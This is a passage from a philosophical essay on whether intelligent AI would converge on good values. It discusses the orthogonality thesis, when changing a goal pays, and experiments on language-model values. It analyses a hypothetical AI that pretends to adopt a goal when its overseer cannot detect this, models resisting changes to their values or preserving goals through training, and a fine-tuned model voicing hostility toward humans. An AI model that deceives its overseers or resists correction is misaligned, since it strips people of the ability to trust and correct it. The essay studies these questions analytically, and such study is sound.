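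The later steps also need more than coherence. A machine could combine everyone's goals coherently while giving most people's goals almost no weight. Petersen mentions the coherent Caligula as a problem for Kantians who hope to get morality from consistency. Caligula could agree that the line between persons is blurred and still want everyone, himself included, to suffer.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument relies on several claims, and he recognised that they are less likely to be true together than separately. For example, if there were six independent claims, each with an 82 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be about 30 per cent (0.82⁶). He also conceded that the argument does not cover goals too simple to need learning. If someone could specify a paperclip by its exact alloy,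 shape and size, a machine might pursue the goal of making paperclips without having to interpret it.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig notes in *Fully autonomous AI* that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. He argues that a general AI could have a fuller autonomy, which includes choosing its own goals. In his view, people who deny this rely on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and a machine may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better.

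Suppose a machine's goal is to please the spirits of a river, and it discovers that there are none. It cannot keep pursuing that goal. It might shut down, look after the river, or try to please the people who believed in the spirits, but its old goal does not determine which. So learning more about the world can force a machine to revise a goal, whether or not moral realism is true. But the sand-counter's goal does not rest on such a mistake, because sand exists. And a machine that has to replace its goal might not choose a better one.

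The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig is still projecting human self-images onto AI. People who imagine a relentless paperclip maximiser are thinking of today's specialised programs, while those who imagine a machine critically reconsidering its life are thinking of a person. The warning is reasonable, but it does not establish which picture is more accurate.

### Learning to care about other people

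Petersen and Totschnig expect a machine's goals to change as it reasons. Peter Railton suggests that a machine might acquire concern for others as it becomes intelligent. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) draws on research into how infants learn. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and by sixteen months they can connect means with goals. At three or four, children question rules given by adults if they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

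Railton thinks these abilities have a common source. Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, and to predict what they will do, she must represent what they want and believe. Just as foraging animals make mental maps that are not centred on their own position, infants come to represent relations between people from a point of view other than their own. If a machine can learn grammar from large amounts of text without being given the rules, perhaps it can learn ethically important patterns from watching people.

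Railton also points out that psychopaths, despite their reputation for cunning, tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing what will go badly for them. Some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but he argues that exploiting a community's knowledge is easier than building and sustaining the community. For example, self-driving cars would learn faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

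Most of this evidence concerns understanding other people, and a good confidence trickster understands his victims very well without caring about them. Railton says that a machine could simulate what others feel without feeling it, provided that it could also give intrinsic weight to their goals when deciding what to do, but the dispute is about whether it would. His remarks about communities give us a reason to expect cooperation among machines that need one another, but less reason to expect concern from a machine that could learn everything it needed by itself.

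Dung reports a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most of the outstanding ones left Germany and Austria. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's values. Many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had an obvious reason to oppose the regime regardless of their intelligence.

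### When changing a goal pays

Whether an agent has reason to preserve its final goal depends on its circumstances. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the captive's code. If the captive adopts the same goal as its captor, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. Judged only by the number of paperclips, the captive should change its goal.

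The sand-counter could face a similar choice. Suppose the owner of the beach threatens to dismantle it unless it comes to care about swimmers as much as sand. If it changes, it will count only 500 million grains this year. If it refuses, and the probability that the owner carries out the threat is q, it can expect to count (1 − q) × 1,000 million. It can therefore expect to count more grains by changing if q is greater than one half.

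It might do better still by only pretending to care about swimmers. If the owner has a probability d of finding out and dismantling it, the system can expect to count (1 − d) × 1,000 million grains, which is more than 500 million whenever d is less than one half. So it has reason to actually change its goal only if the owner can see what its goal is.

This agrees with Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), who think, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, that three conditions cover most cases in which a machine would want to change its goal. The machine must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. The last condition may be hard to meet because, as Petersen points out, it is unclear how to read a system's values from its physical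 or computational structure.

One reason for an intelligent system to change its final goals is to make others trust its promises. Suppose Alice will help a machine only if she expects a reward, but once she has helped, the machine gains nothing by rewarding her. If the machine could visibly alter itself to hate breaking its word, she would trust it and both would benefit. One of Kant's selfish devils could not make this offer because, unlike the altered machine, he would still want to cheat as soon as he could do so safely.

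The same reasoning can lead to worse changes. In a negotiation over $100, a machine might gain by making itself unable to bear receiving less than $80. But if the other side had done the same, neither would get anything. A series of changes can also end badly by the machine's original standard. To win an ally, a machine that loves paperclips might agree to care equally about thumbtacks. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips might then threaten the two allies with war. The first machine now cares enough about thumbtacks to give in, and it ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips.

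Miller and colleagues use such cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version holds only that more or less any combination of the two is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count against the strong version, because a more intelligent machine under threat would give up a goal that a less intelligent one might keep. The examples don't count against the weak version, which is all that Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle requires.

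They accept that the full thesis applies to a machine far more powerful than anything around it, since it need not care how others treat it. Unfortunately, this is the machine people worry about most. At the other extreme, if many equally matched machines competed for barely enough resources to survive, each might give up almost all of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. Their goals might then converge, but on whatever helped them survive.

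None of these changes happens because the new goal is better. If the captor in Häggström's example had been Caligula, the paperclip maximiser would have adopted cruelty for the same reason.

### How training gives a system its goals

So far we have supposed that a machine decides whether to change its goal, but today developers shape AI systems by training them, mostly without asking the systems. Dung's second explanation of why machines might differ from people is based on this training. Reinforcement learning can make a system skilled at collecting more or less any reward, so its skill does not seem to determine its goal. Dung notes that commercial language models, the systems behind chatbots, also go through a form of reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text.

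Dung recognises several limits to this argument, besides the question of whether every kind of reward could teach a system a wide range of abilities. A system cannot learn from a reward that comes too rarely. Some philosophers doubt that systems trained only by imitation or prediction have goals. Dung also uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in a system's behaviour.

The goal a system learns can also differ from the reward used to train it. A dog that gets a biscuit for fetching the newspaper may come to enjoy fetching newspapers and carry on when the biscuits stop. Likewise, a system might come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. So even if designers can choose any reward, they can't choose the resulting goal as freely.

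### Experiments on language models

If reasoning well led every system to the same values, we might expect more capable models to have more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern. They described 500 possible outcomes and asked various language models which they preferred in each of many pairs. For each model, they then assigned the outcomes the utilities that best fitted its choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested. More capable models also had more similar utilities.

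The models seem to converge, but not on anything Kant would recognise. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, whereas Kant held that all persons have equal dignity. A simpler explanation than reason is that the models learned from much the same text and went through similar training, which could lead them to agree even on mistakes. A forced choice between two sentences may also reveal little about what a model would do.

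The same study found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their future values, as the argument for goal preservation predicts, although the models were only answering questions about such changes.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, changed a model's apparent values directly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it eight selected open-ended questions on other subjects, and it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave human beings. The original model gave none. The researchers counted only coherent answers, so incoherence does not explain the result.

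In a second version, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but training on it did not have this effect. Kant would have said that the two assistants acted on different maxims. The model seems to have learned something about why the code was written, as well as how to write it.

The experiment offers some support to both sides. A little training changed the model's answers about right and wrong without any argument that its old ones were mistaken, and without making it incoherent. This is expected if values and skill can vary separately. But one kind of bad behaviour spread to many others, so a model's values may be connected with one another. Railton's suggestion requires a connection between values and general competence, and the experiment did not show one.

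A model might also try to preserve its goals deliberately. During training, it could reason about how its actions would affect later models, and act to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. The same reasoning could preserve bad goals. It could also cause problems when the model meant well, for instance if the developers had changed their minds.

We cannot learn from the two experiments whether reason counts against bad goals, because neither had a model with a settled goal reflect on it at length and then keep it or give it up. Even if one had, we would need to know whether the model was responding to an argument or repeating what people in its training text say when they change their minds. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced its answer. Kant thought it impossible to establish from experience that a person had acted from duty alone, and it is no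 easier to establish this about a language model.

### Whether reason binds these systems at all

A Kantian may doubt that such experiments involve the right kind of subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's ethics, revised in October 2025, argues that we are nowhere near creating an artificial moral person. To be one, a system would have to see itself as able to go beyond its instructions, as having a power of reason that does more than find means to ends, and as bound by standards it imposes on itself. It would have to see itself this way necessarily, not just when someone prompts it to.

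The entry does not base this on how well AI systems solve problems, so better results in mathematics or programming would not answer it. A system that consistently treated its instructions as open to question would be more relevant. But the entry points out that Kant said much less about how we recognise other moral persons than about how we must regard ourselves. He relied on an analogy between other people and us, which becomes weaker with a system that may be imitating us, may see itself quite differently, or may have no conception of itself.

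This would be a reason for caution if a model wrote about protecting its goals from training. When a person worries about what she will become, we assume she has some idea of herself as lasting through the change. A model that writes similar sentences has learned from many people who had that idea, so the sentences are weak evidence that the model has it too, though they don't show that it lacks it.

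If the entry is right, present AI systems, like calculators and hurricanes, have no duties and cannot be virtuous or wicked. A system that deceived a lender would not be acting contrary to reason in Kant's sense, because it would not be acting on a maxim. This removes one reason to hope that such a system would correct a bad goal, since the moral law would not apply to it.

A greater concern in the entry is that people will treat a machine as responsible for what its makers and users do. On this view, if a paperclip maximiser begins to dismantle the town, the people who built it should have known better, and there is no point in asking whether the machine should have.
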